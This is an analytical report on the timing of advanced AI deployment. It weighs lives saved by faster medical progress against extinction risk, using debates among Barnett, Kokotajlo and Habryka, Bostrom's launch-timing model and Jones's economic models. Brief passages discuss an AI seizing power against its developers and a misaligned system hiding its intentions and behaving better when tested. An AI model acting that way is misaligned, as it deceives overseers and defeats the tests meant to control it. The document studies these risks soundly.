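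Even that is a little high. If the launch had gone well, the people whom extinction kills would eventually have received the extra 10 years too, so they lose 50 years each and the figure is 0.15. More generally, if a patient gains *g* years,

break-even reduction at the ceiling ≈ 0.76 × *g* / (40 + *g*)

A gain of 40 years gives 0.38 points, 100 years gives 0.54, and 1,000 years gives 0.73. As the gain in lifespan grows, the figure rises back towards about 0.76 but never goes above it, as long as every year of life has equal weight. A cure for ageing therefore strengthens the argument for speed only up to a limit, because each patient who dies waiting for it loses centuries, but extinction would take the same centuries from everybody else.

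Counting years of life also includes a benefit of delay that counting deaths leaves out. If the launch is going to kill everyone, launching a year later gives 8.2 billion people another year of life. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and research cannot lower it. A year of delay then adds 820 million years of life in expectation. If treatments add only 10 years per patient, their late arrival loses about 560 million. The delay is worthwhile even though it makes the launch no safer, and the same is true of each further year of delay.

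For this to happen, the risk has to be above 7% if patients gain 10 years, 23% if they gain 40, and 88% if they gain 1,000. One participant in an online debate guessed that people using ordinary moral judgement, and considering only those now alive, would favour waiting indefinitely once a launch was expected to kill somewhere between 5% and 20% of humanity. That range fits the calculation for modest gains in lifespan, but not if AI would cure ageing, because then nearly everything people stand to gain would come after the launch.

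### Barnett's comparison

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, has argued more forcefully than most for speeding up AI to help people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he bases his case largely on the benefits to these billions of people, through prosperity and new products as well as medicine.

In one forum exchange, Barnett replied to someone who had once written that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe was enough to justify working on the problem. He supposed that the chance was 2% and that a ten-year pause would halve it. He took deaths to be about 63 million a year now and 74 million in 2035, and used 68 million as a rough average. By this method, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population, in exchange for removing one percentage point of risk. He noted that this is more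 than the combined toll of both world wars, the Mongol conquests and several of the worst civil wars in Chinese history. He added that a two-year pause that also halved the risk would still not be justified, because it would lead to 136 million deaths, or 1.7% of the population.

Barnett assumed the upper limit, that AI would have prevented all of those deaths from the start. With a plateau of 20 million deaths prevented a year, the ten-year pause leads to 200 million additional deaths, or 2.4% of the population, and still fails the test. The two-year pause leads to 40 million, or 0.5%, and passes easily. So under much more cautious assumptions about medicine, only his conclusion about the long pause holds.

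The comparison also depends on a low starting risk, because a pause can't remove more risk than exists. At 0.76 percentage points a year, a pause that eliminated a 2% risk could last 2.6 years before it caused more deaths than it prevented. A pause that eliminated a 10% risk could last 13 years.

The person Barnett was answering accepted the rule that a pause is a bad idea if it removes less than about one point a year and future lives count for nothing, but they expected a pause to remove notably more.

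A similar exchange took place on LessWrong, in the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), a post that argued against trusting governments with AI. Barnett said a one-year pause would have to improve the chance of a good outcome by 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, because 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the pandemic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that this was "the number to beat" for people who care mainly about those now alive. He thought a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the chance by at least ten points. Barnett replied that he put the whole risk at not much more than 10%, so almost nothing could lower it by that much. He found it plausible that a pause could lower it by more than 0.7 points, but he was sceptical of the ways people said it would help.

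Kokotajlo also guessed that a one-year pause would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If the first year removes 10 points, the other nine together remove another 10, or about 1.1 points each. That is only just above the threshold, even on his optimistic view of what a pause can do. The benefit of each further year should be compared with the deaths from that year of delay, because averaging over all ten years would make the later ones look better than they are.

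Barnett's doubts are mostly about what researchers could achieve during a pause. He thinks safety research depends on feedback from building and using new systems, which a pause would interrupt, and he worries about the powers governments would need to enforce one. But in his forum comments, he says developers should balance faster progress against safety, and that his position makes sense for people who think the risk is low or doubt that delay would reduce it much.

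Barnett's estimate of the risk may also be too narrow a measure of what a pause could prevent, because it leaves out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. He puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years at roughly 4%, and one of his critics put it at about 6%. The critic also saw a 30% chance that advanced AI, if people build it, seizes power against its developers' intentions. The critic guessed that such a takeover would have a one-in-four chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of humanity on average. Allowing for a 15% chance that nobody builds such AI, expected deaths come to about 13% of the population. The critic thought a well-timed two-year pause could cut the chance of a takeover by a third to a half, which would save about 4% to 6% of humanity in expectation. That is 2 to 3 percentage points for each year of delay,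 roughly three or four times the ceiling.

### The objection that the rule leads to extinction

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the rule itself. He argued that people who slow down only when each year of delay removes more than one percentage point of risk are accepting at least a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for speed. If they followed that policy consistently, he said, humanity would more likely than not be extinct within 100 years. His arithmetic is right, since a 1% annual risk compounds to a 63% chance of extinction over a century, and a 0.76% annual risk compounds to 53%.

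Another participant answered that the choice does not recur every year. Someone who wants as many living people as possible to have very long lives faces one large gamble of this kind, over advanced AI, and has no reason to take more afterward.

This reply seems right. The break-even figure also depends on how many people are dying. If the launch goes well and medicine stops ageing, deaths fall to about 6 million a year once the treatments have spread. The most risk that anyone could justify taking for a year's faster progress then falls roughly tenfold, from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.07.

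Habryka's second point, which is harder to answer, is that the rule can favour launching at any level of risk short of certain extinction if the risk is falling slowly enough. Suppose a launch today has a 40% chance of killing everyone, safety research lowers that by 0.3 points a year, and a successful launch would cure ageing. Allowing for the chance that the launch fails, a year of delay would have to remove about 0.45 points to be worthwhile, so the rule favours launching at once. In Habryka's own example, someone who cares only about living people, and who thinks safe AGI would take more than 50 years, should have accepted any chance of extinction below 50% to get AGI sooner, because most of those people would otherwise die of old age.

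He probably made the gamble look somewhat better than it is. He used a table from ChatGPT in which 49% of the people now alive die within 30 years. At 70 million deaths a year, total deaths over that period would equal about 26% of the current population, and some of the dead would be people not yet born. So the wait would have to be longer than the 35 years or so he suggested to justify a 50% risk.

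His main point still stands. Anyone who counts only living people and expects AI to cure ageing has to accept very large risks if safety research is slow enough. Habryka doesn't hold that view, and he thinks the mistake is leaving out future people. He also said that even if he left them out, he would still think it foolish to rush towards AGI as companies are doing now.

The debate was also about whether ordinary morality gives every death the same weight. Barnett thought most people would demand a reduction in risk of close to one point per year of delay, since societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. A critic thought the figure was closer to 0.1, because people care more about their children growing up than about old people living longer. The critic guessed that most people would weigh the death of a child or young adult five to ten times as heavily as the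 loss of extra years in extreme old age. If each death caused by delay counts a fifth as much as a death in a catastrophe, the ceiling drops from 0.76 points to 0.15. Healthcare spending is weak evidence either way, because voters have never had to choose between healthcare and preventing extinction.

### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the middle assumption about medicine, under which a year of delay has to remove 0.24 points.

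| Input | Range | Break-even risk reduction per year of delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted per year at full effect | 2.5 million to 62 million | 0.03 to 0.76 |
| Years of life each patient gains | 10 to 1,000 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| How much AI speeds up medical research | 2 times to 10 times | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Period over which deaths count, with a steady 20-year rollout | First 10 years to the long run | 0.12 to 0.24 |
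| Chance that the launch ends in catastrophe | 50% down to 2% | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The estimate depends most on the number of deaths that medicine could avert, which changes it by a factor of about 25. Most of that range comes from whether AI would find a treatment for ageing. The length of patients' extra lives changes the estimate by a factor of about five, and each of the other assumptions changes it by a factor of roughly two.

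The total risk determines how effective the extra research has to be. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. At 10%, a year's delay has to remove about 2.4% of the existing risk on the middle assumption about medicine, and about 8% at the ceiling. At Barnett's 4%, those figures rise to about 6% and 19%. The target for one year of research is therefore fairly modest if Hubinger is right but demanding if the risk is low.

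People disagree even more about how much risk a year of delay would remove. Kokotajlo's figure of ten points is 13 times the ceiling of about 0.76, so if he is right, a one-year pause would not be a mistake under any assumption about medicine. If Barnett is right that a pause would remove almost no risk, say a hundredth of a point, even the low estimate of the medical benefit would outweigh that reduction. A better forecast of medicine would change the decision only for someone who thinks a year of delay removes between about 0.03 and 0.76 points.

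## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

A break-even figure can show whether one more year of delay is worthwhile, but not how many years to wait in total. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and looks for the launch date that would give people now alive the longest lives on average. He sets aside questions he calls arcane, such as whether the world is a simulation.

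### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom argues that people will still die of disease and old age if they refuse to build superintelligence, so he thinks it is misleading to compare building it to Russian roulette, as some writers do. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease, who can expect to live several more months without a bypass. The patient's risk of dying is small on any given day but adds up over time. The operation might kill them, but if it succeeds they gain many years in better health. Whether and when to have it depends on how they feel about risk, how much they value distant years, and whether a better surgeon might become available.

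He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, they have about 1,400, because he assumes that medicine would stop ageing. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

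This is true for any *x* below 97%. At a risk of 96%, for example, people would live another 56 years on average, but that average combines a 96% chance of immediate death with a 4% chance of living another 1,400 years.

The highest acceptable risk is much lower if medicine achieves less. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years to live instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good as life is now.

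The 97% figure is the threshold for preferring a launch to never launching. Launching at a risk of 96% is therefore better than never launching, but it may be far worse than launching in ten years. Similarly, a patient facing an operation that kills 96 in 100 people should usually wait if surgeons are getting better at it every year.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model has three assumptions:

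- Before the launch, everyone has the same mortality hazard, *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
- After a successful launch, the hazard falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.
- A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and safety progress lowers that risk by a fraction *g* each year. If *g* is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

The risk falls continuously at a rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), which is about 0.105 when *g* is 10%. After *t* years, the risk is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*). (In the earlier inequality, *r* stood for the total fall in risk.) Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, but accepts that real deployment would probably be gradual.

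To find the best date, suppose that the risk has fallen to *P* and ask what a person gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, there are two gains and one loss:

- The person lives another year of ordinary life, which is worth 1 year.
- The risk falls by *r* × *P*. A successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ = 1,400 years, so this is worth *rP*/*m*₁ years.
- The person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch. The launch would have given them (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years on average, so this costs *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years.

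When the risk is high, the gains are usually larger. As it falls, the gains shrink, because 10% of a small risk is less than 10% of a large one. The loss grows, because missing a safer launch means missing more. The best time to launch is when gains and loss are equal:

1 + *rP*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

Solving for *P* gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

*P*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

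The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to *P*\*:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the model recommends launching at once.

With safety progress of 10% a year, *P*\* is 18.6%. The table applies the formula to three starting risks. The gains and losses are the report's own calculations.

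| Risk today | Gain per year of waiting, at first | Loss per year of waiting, at first | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years of life | 33 years of life | None | 5% |
| 20% | 30 years | 28 years | About 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 75 years | 18 years | About 9.4 years | 18.6% |

The starting risk affects how long to wait but not the risk at which to launch. Someone who starts at a 50% risk and someone who starts at 95% should both launch once the risk falls to 18.6%, though the second has to wait six years longer.

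In the 50% case, waiting raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch (these and the next figures are the report's own calculations). In the 20% case, waiting makes little difference. The eight-month wait adds less than a year to an average of 1,120, and waiting three years would lose only about eight years. The exact dates therefore matter little when the risk is already near the threshold, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

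### Fast and slow safety progress

The next table shows the results for different rates of safety progress.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
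| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

The thresholds are the report's own calculations. The waits match those in Bostrom's table, except that for a risk of 95% and progress of 1%, he prints 14.3 years. That looks like a mistake, since his formula gives 31.4 years.

In Bostrom's model, the best launch date is early when safety research makes either very fast or very slow progress. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, the danger is nearly gone after two years, so waiting longer gains little. When research removes almost none of the risk, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer. The best wait is longest at rates in between. From a starting risk of 50%, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by a little under 8% a year (the report's own calculation).

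The model's most alarming result comes when progress is slow. If the risk is 50% and falls by 2% a year, a year of waiting removes only one percentage point, and under the model the best choice is to launch immediately. Habryka identified this problem with counting only living people, and the formula makes it precise. Someone who gives weight to future generations could conclude from the same slow progress that nobody should launch for a very long time.

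The recommendation therefore depends heavily on *g*, which nobody has measured.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. All the waits below assume safety progress of 10% a year.

| Version of the model | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
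| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good after launch | None | 4.1 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about as much as 33 years enjoyed immediately, and the 40 years people expect without it are worth about 18. Success then offers less than twice what people would have without it, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44% (these are the report's own calculations). With less to gain, people should accept less risk and wait longer.

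A better life after the launch shortens the wait, because each year of waiting is another year of the worse life, but only up to a point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely better, someone facing a 50% risk should still wait about 3.6 years (the report's own calculation), because they would care most about their chance of reaching that life.

The effect of the discount rate also depends on how good life is after the launch. A higher rate always lengthens the wait if life is no better than before, but shortens it if life is twice as good, because impatient people want the better life sooner. In the second case, Bostrom's tables show the wait falling from 7.7 years to 5.7 as the discount rate rises from 1.5% to 5%, given a starting risk of 50%.

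Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this risk aversion by making each extra year worth less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. Under his main estimate, doubling the remaining years makes them worth about 1.7 times as much. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip, but would accept one that multiplied their remaining life by more than about 2.6 if they won (the report's own calculation). Many people would probably want a larger gain than that, so the adjustment may be too small.

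The model's constant death rate matters more than the other simplifications. Giving everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year produces the right average of 40 more years of life, but it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At that rate, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. The real share is about 8%, because most people are young or middle-aged and their risk of death is low now and will rise later.

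A rough correction is to let the death rate among people now alive start at its true figure of 0.76% a year and rise steadily to about 1.1% after 20 years. With safety progress of 10% and no discounting, this lengthens the best wait from eight months to about nine years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 17 if it is 50% (the report's own calculations). If the initial risk is 5%, launching immediately is still best. So even for someone who accepts Bostrom's ethics and his medical forecast, the simple model's launch dates are too early when the risk is moderate or high.

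### Pausing once the system exists

Nobody can launch AGI yet, so Bostrom also considers a model with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch.

He expects safety research to go faster at the start of Phase 2. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can examine the actual system, run it under tight restrictions, and use it to help with the research. The easiest problems get solved first, however, and progress then slows. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at these rates:

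| Stage of the pause | Length | Fall in risk per year | What remains of a 50% risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 20% or 15% |
| Very slow progress | Indefinite | 2% | Falls slowly towards zero |

The last column is the report's own calculation. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months, and then, at the lower rate, by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five years.

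If AGI were ready today and progress in the third stage were 5% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to launch at once if the risk were 1%, pause for 3.6 months if it were 5%, and pause for 1.3 years if it were 20% or 50%. At 80% or above, the best pause would be 6.3 years. When AGI is further off, the pauses are usually shorter because research in Phase 1 has already removed some of the risk.

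The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years appear repeatedly in Bostrom's results. They are the points at which he assumed progress would slow. The model shows that people should pause while safety research is going quickly and launch when it slows. This is sensible, but the lengths of the pauses come almost directly from the stage lengths he chose. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect faster progress once the system exists, but he has no data on how much faster it would be or how long it would last. If the rapid stage took four years instead of four months, the best pause could be years longer.

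Bostrom also calculates the best plan if people could choose the length of Phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away by default, the risk is 50%, and research lowers it by 5% a year until then. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been ready. For starting risks of 50% or less, it is best to skip Phase 1 completely in every scenario where it can be shortened.

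This result is less convincing than the case for a pause. In the model, the burst of progress in Phase 2 is equally large however little time researchers have had to prepare. In practice, they would probably learn much less from a finished system if they had not already developed the tools to study it. Hurrying through Phase 1 could also leave a developer with no lead over competitors, and therefore no time to pause. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, since it depends on technical difficulty and competition between companies. He thinks the length of the pause is more likely to be a choice.

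The recommended pause also depends on the death rate while people wait. Systems just short of AGI might raise that rate by helping people make biological weapons or start wars, which would favor a shorter pause. In the first scenario above, doubling the death rate cuts the recommended pause at 20% risk from 1.3 years to about 6.6 months. Better medicine before the launch would favor a longer pause.

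Bostrom advises developers to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down just before and during deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comparing development to a ship that should cross the open sea quickly and then slow down for the last stretch, where a collision is most likely. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that giving priority to the old and the sick would favour an earlier launch.

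### Deciding after tests

So far the model has assumed that people know the risk. In another version, they start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and they learn more from tests. Developers run a new test each time research has cut the system's risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time.

These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but bad at distinguishing between moderately dangerous ones. A system with a risk of 80% has about one chance in 600 of passing four tests in a row, compared with 41% for a system with a risk of 20% and 66% for one with a risk of 10%. Even one result is informative at the start, though. If people could run a test before any further research, a pass would lower their average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%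 (all figures are the report's own calculations).

The best plan then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing tests and keep working on it if it fails. Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it increases the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it cuts the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly increases the risk, because developers no longer spend years improving systems that were probably safe already. Testing leaves people better off on average in both scenarios.

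The model assumes that each test is independent and that a dangerous system doesn't behave better because someone is testing it. The second assumption may be the hardest to meet. In a criticism of Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its intentions and its abilities, and he sees signs that current systems are starting to develop the awareness needed to do this. If a system can recognise a test, ten passes in a row may provide little more evidence than one. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

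### Are the main assumptions too quiet?

Commenting on Bostrom's paper on LessWrong, Habryka argued that the choice of ethical view practically determines the answer. He reasoned that if one assumes humanity should gamble almost anything to make the present generation immortal, and that only AI can do it, it follows that humanity should gamble on AI. He thought a good paper would have stated those assumptions at the start and shown how sensitive the conclusions are to them. He compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone willing to kill anyone who stands between them and a longer life.

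Bostrom answered, "More up front than in the title?" The subtitle is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. Habryka replied that the subtitle describes something else, because existing people care about the future of humanity and might well be horrified by a plan that risked ending it, even if the plan offered them longer lives.

Each of them has a point. Bostrom announces the person-affecting view in the abstract and explains it before presenting any model, so it's unfair to accuse him of hiding it. But he leaves it out of his most memorable sentences. He opens the abstract by saying that superintelligence is like risky surgery, and in the conclusion he calls this the appropriate analogy. He doesn't add in either sentence that the comparison works only if the survival of humanity has no value beyond the survival of its present members. In the version of the paper on his website, he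 writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version, it "becomes plausible". The second wording is more accurate, because the answer depends so much on safety progress.

Habryka also said that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on very slim chances of immortality. The chances can't be quite as slim as he suggests, because a gamble on living 1,400 years beats 40 years of ordinary life only if it is at least 2.9% likely to succeed. But the reasoning would have favored using a medieval alchemist's elixir that had a 5% chance of working and a 95% chance of killing everyone (this report's calculation). Most people today are presumably glad that nobody could take that gamble.

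Bostrom's broader defence is that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He pointed out that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. One participant who disagreed with his conclusions still defended this approach as normal philosophy. It seems reasonable, as long as readers don't treat the answer as complete.

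### What the model counts as a bad outcome

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model counts years of well-being and ignores most of what people want. He said that people want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and some would like to live in a world they can understand. He added that in the surgery analogy, a social planner schedules the operation without asking the patient.

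Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one. In the paper, he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside. This is a large omission, because no opposing group of people wants humanity to end, so nothing cancels that wish out.

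In the main text, Bostrom defines the risk as the probability that AI kills everyone, but in footnote 21 he writes that it could more generally be "the expected fraction of the human population that dies". On that reading, a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to one that is certain to kill half of humanity. A different problem is then that, by the model's standard, a launch certain to kill 97% of people, about 8 billion, would be acceptable as long as the remaining 3% lived for another 1,400 years. Average remaining life would be 42 years, slightly more than the current 40 (the report's own calculation).

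A defender could say that nobody knows in advance who will die, so each person faces the same odds in both cases. People accept some policies on this basis, such as a vaccine that may kill a few recipients but improves everyone's chances. But a vaccine prevents more deaths than it causes, whereas this launch would kill nearly everyone to give a few people very long lives. Comparing averages doesn't distinguish these two policies, so anyone who finds the launch monstrous needs a rule that also depends on how the years are distributed, or on whether the victims agreed.

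The footnote also assumes that the survivors get all the benefits. If a launch went badly enough to kill half of humanity, the AI responsible would not necessarily go on to cure ageing for the other half. The model therefore probably overstates the value of launching when the risk is of a partial catastrophe.

Another commenter thought that failure could be worse than death, because a few powerful people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others replied that people would have no economic reason to exploit human workers when machines were better at everything. The commenter answered that the powerful may enjoy dominating others. Bostrom's formula can include such outcomes if failure gets a negative value. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching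 would fall from 97% to about 49%. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10%, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 16 (the report's own calculations).

One participant pointed out that similar arithmetic supports cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. A person who tries it risks very little and endangers nobody else. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, though hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that progress in cryonics, or in medicine for ageing, would justify a later launch. If people became safe individually and collectively, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

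### Häggström's attack and the fear of misuse

Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper as a motte and bailey, suggesting that AI should go faster and then, when challenged, retreating to the claim that they had only described a calculation with stated assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He said the same had happened with much of his other writing, and that he has no particular talent for staying on message. Another commenter was not satisfied and told him that Bostrom knew plenty of people who could have helped him add a few clarifying sentences.

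*…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a later LessWrong post, repeats Bostrom's line about surgery, but only after asking the reader to suppose that they would not sacrifice people who are dying now for people who may never exist. Politicians or company executives might not be as careful to state that assumption.

Häggström makes the charge more angrily. He considers Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, and the paper shocked him. He calls the passage that restricts the analysis to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can say that the recommendations come from the calculation and are not his own. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later, especially since he believes there may not be a later.

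Häggström's criticism is partly fair. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, but then offers a slogan that sounds very much like a policy recommendation. He has also said that the companion analysis, from the perspective of minimising existential risk, might never get written. But Häggström exaggerates when he describes the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead. He mentions that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the paper's models even at a risk of 95%. In the one-phase models, this happens only when safety research makes no progress and every future year counts equally. With 3% discounting, the best choice in the same situation is never to launch. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice even in the simple model is to wait more than 15 years.

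Häggström's criticism of the model's treatment of preferences is stronger. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks they would find the question absurd. This is a guess, but Bostrom doesn't have a survey either, and his estimates of risk aversion come from studies of ordinary health choices. One could reply that people misunderstand their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly. Häggström regards that reply as paternalism, and he is not willing to accept it when the gamble carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

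He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he admits may be too much to ask. He finds nothing about consent in the paper and sees "a shockingly elitist mindset" in the omission. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly answers this by explaining why someone might do the calculation without settling who gets to act on it. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and an analysis of the options can help them make it. He added that the processes that determine when AI arrives are unlikely to be ideal or fully legitimate, so the practical question may be how people can influence them.

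Häggström writes that the prospect of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He worried in particular that it would encourage Amodei to race ahead. Amodei has since called for slower growth in AI capabilities.

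## Economic models that weigh longer lives against extinction

Bostrom's model allows life after a launch to be twice or ten times as good as life now, but it gives no way to choose between those numbers. Economists have some evidence about them, because people already trade money against the risk of death when they choose jobs or buy cars. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life.

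In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses estimates of the value of life to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. He takes $10 million as the typical value of remaining life for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000. The average American consumes goods and services worth about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The ratio is well above one because losing a year means losing everything in it, including things worth far more to the person than they cost.

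### How long to run a dangerous source of growth

In Jones's first model, a planner decides for everyone how long to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and humanity has a chance *δ* of going extinct each year. (In Bostrom's model, *g* stood for safety progress.) To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. If people survive, they consume the same amount every year afterward.

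Let *u*(*c*) be how good a year of life is at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. If the AI runs for *T* years, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = *c*₀ × e^(*gT*)

Running the AI for slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. Per extra year, the planner loses a share *δ* of everything, which is *δ* × *u*(*c*). Consumption rises by *g* × *c*, and each extra unit is worth *u*′(*c*), so the gain is *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). The planner should stop when the two are equal:

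*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*

The planner stops when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals growth divided by hazard. Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides of this condition equally, so they cancel out.

If growth is 10% a year and the hazard is 1%, the ratio is 10, while a year of life starts out worth six years of consumption. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises towards 10. How quickly it rises depends on relative risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and when *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

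If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, then with logarithmic utility both *u*(*c*) and *v*(*c*) equal 6 + ln *c*. They reach 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means people consume about 55 times as much as now. At 10% annual growth, that takes 40 years. With a 1% annual extinction risk, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

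With *γ* at 2, *u*(*c*) is 7 − 1/*c* and *v*(*c*) is 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes only 4.5 years. These results match the ones in Jones's 2023 working paper, which also covers a *γ* of 3:

| Relative risk aversion | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of running AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
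| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the value of *γ*. Jones calls both hazards "completely made up", and doubling the hazard from 1% to 2% cuts the AI's use from 40 years to none.

A safer AI can also lead the planner to accept more total risk. With logarithmic utility and a hazard of 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50% chance of extinction. As the hazard gets smaller, the total risk the planner accepts approaches 63%. When *γ* is 2, the total risk does not exceed about 5.4% at any hazard. These figures are the report's own calculations.

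The results differ because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore make life only 17% better than an average American's life now, and few people would risk much for that. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and Jones shows that the planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result he finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* uses a separate model with the same dividing line. When risk aversion is above 1, its planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

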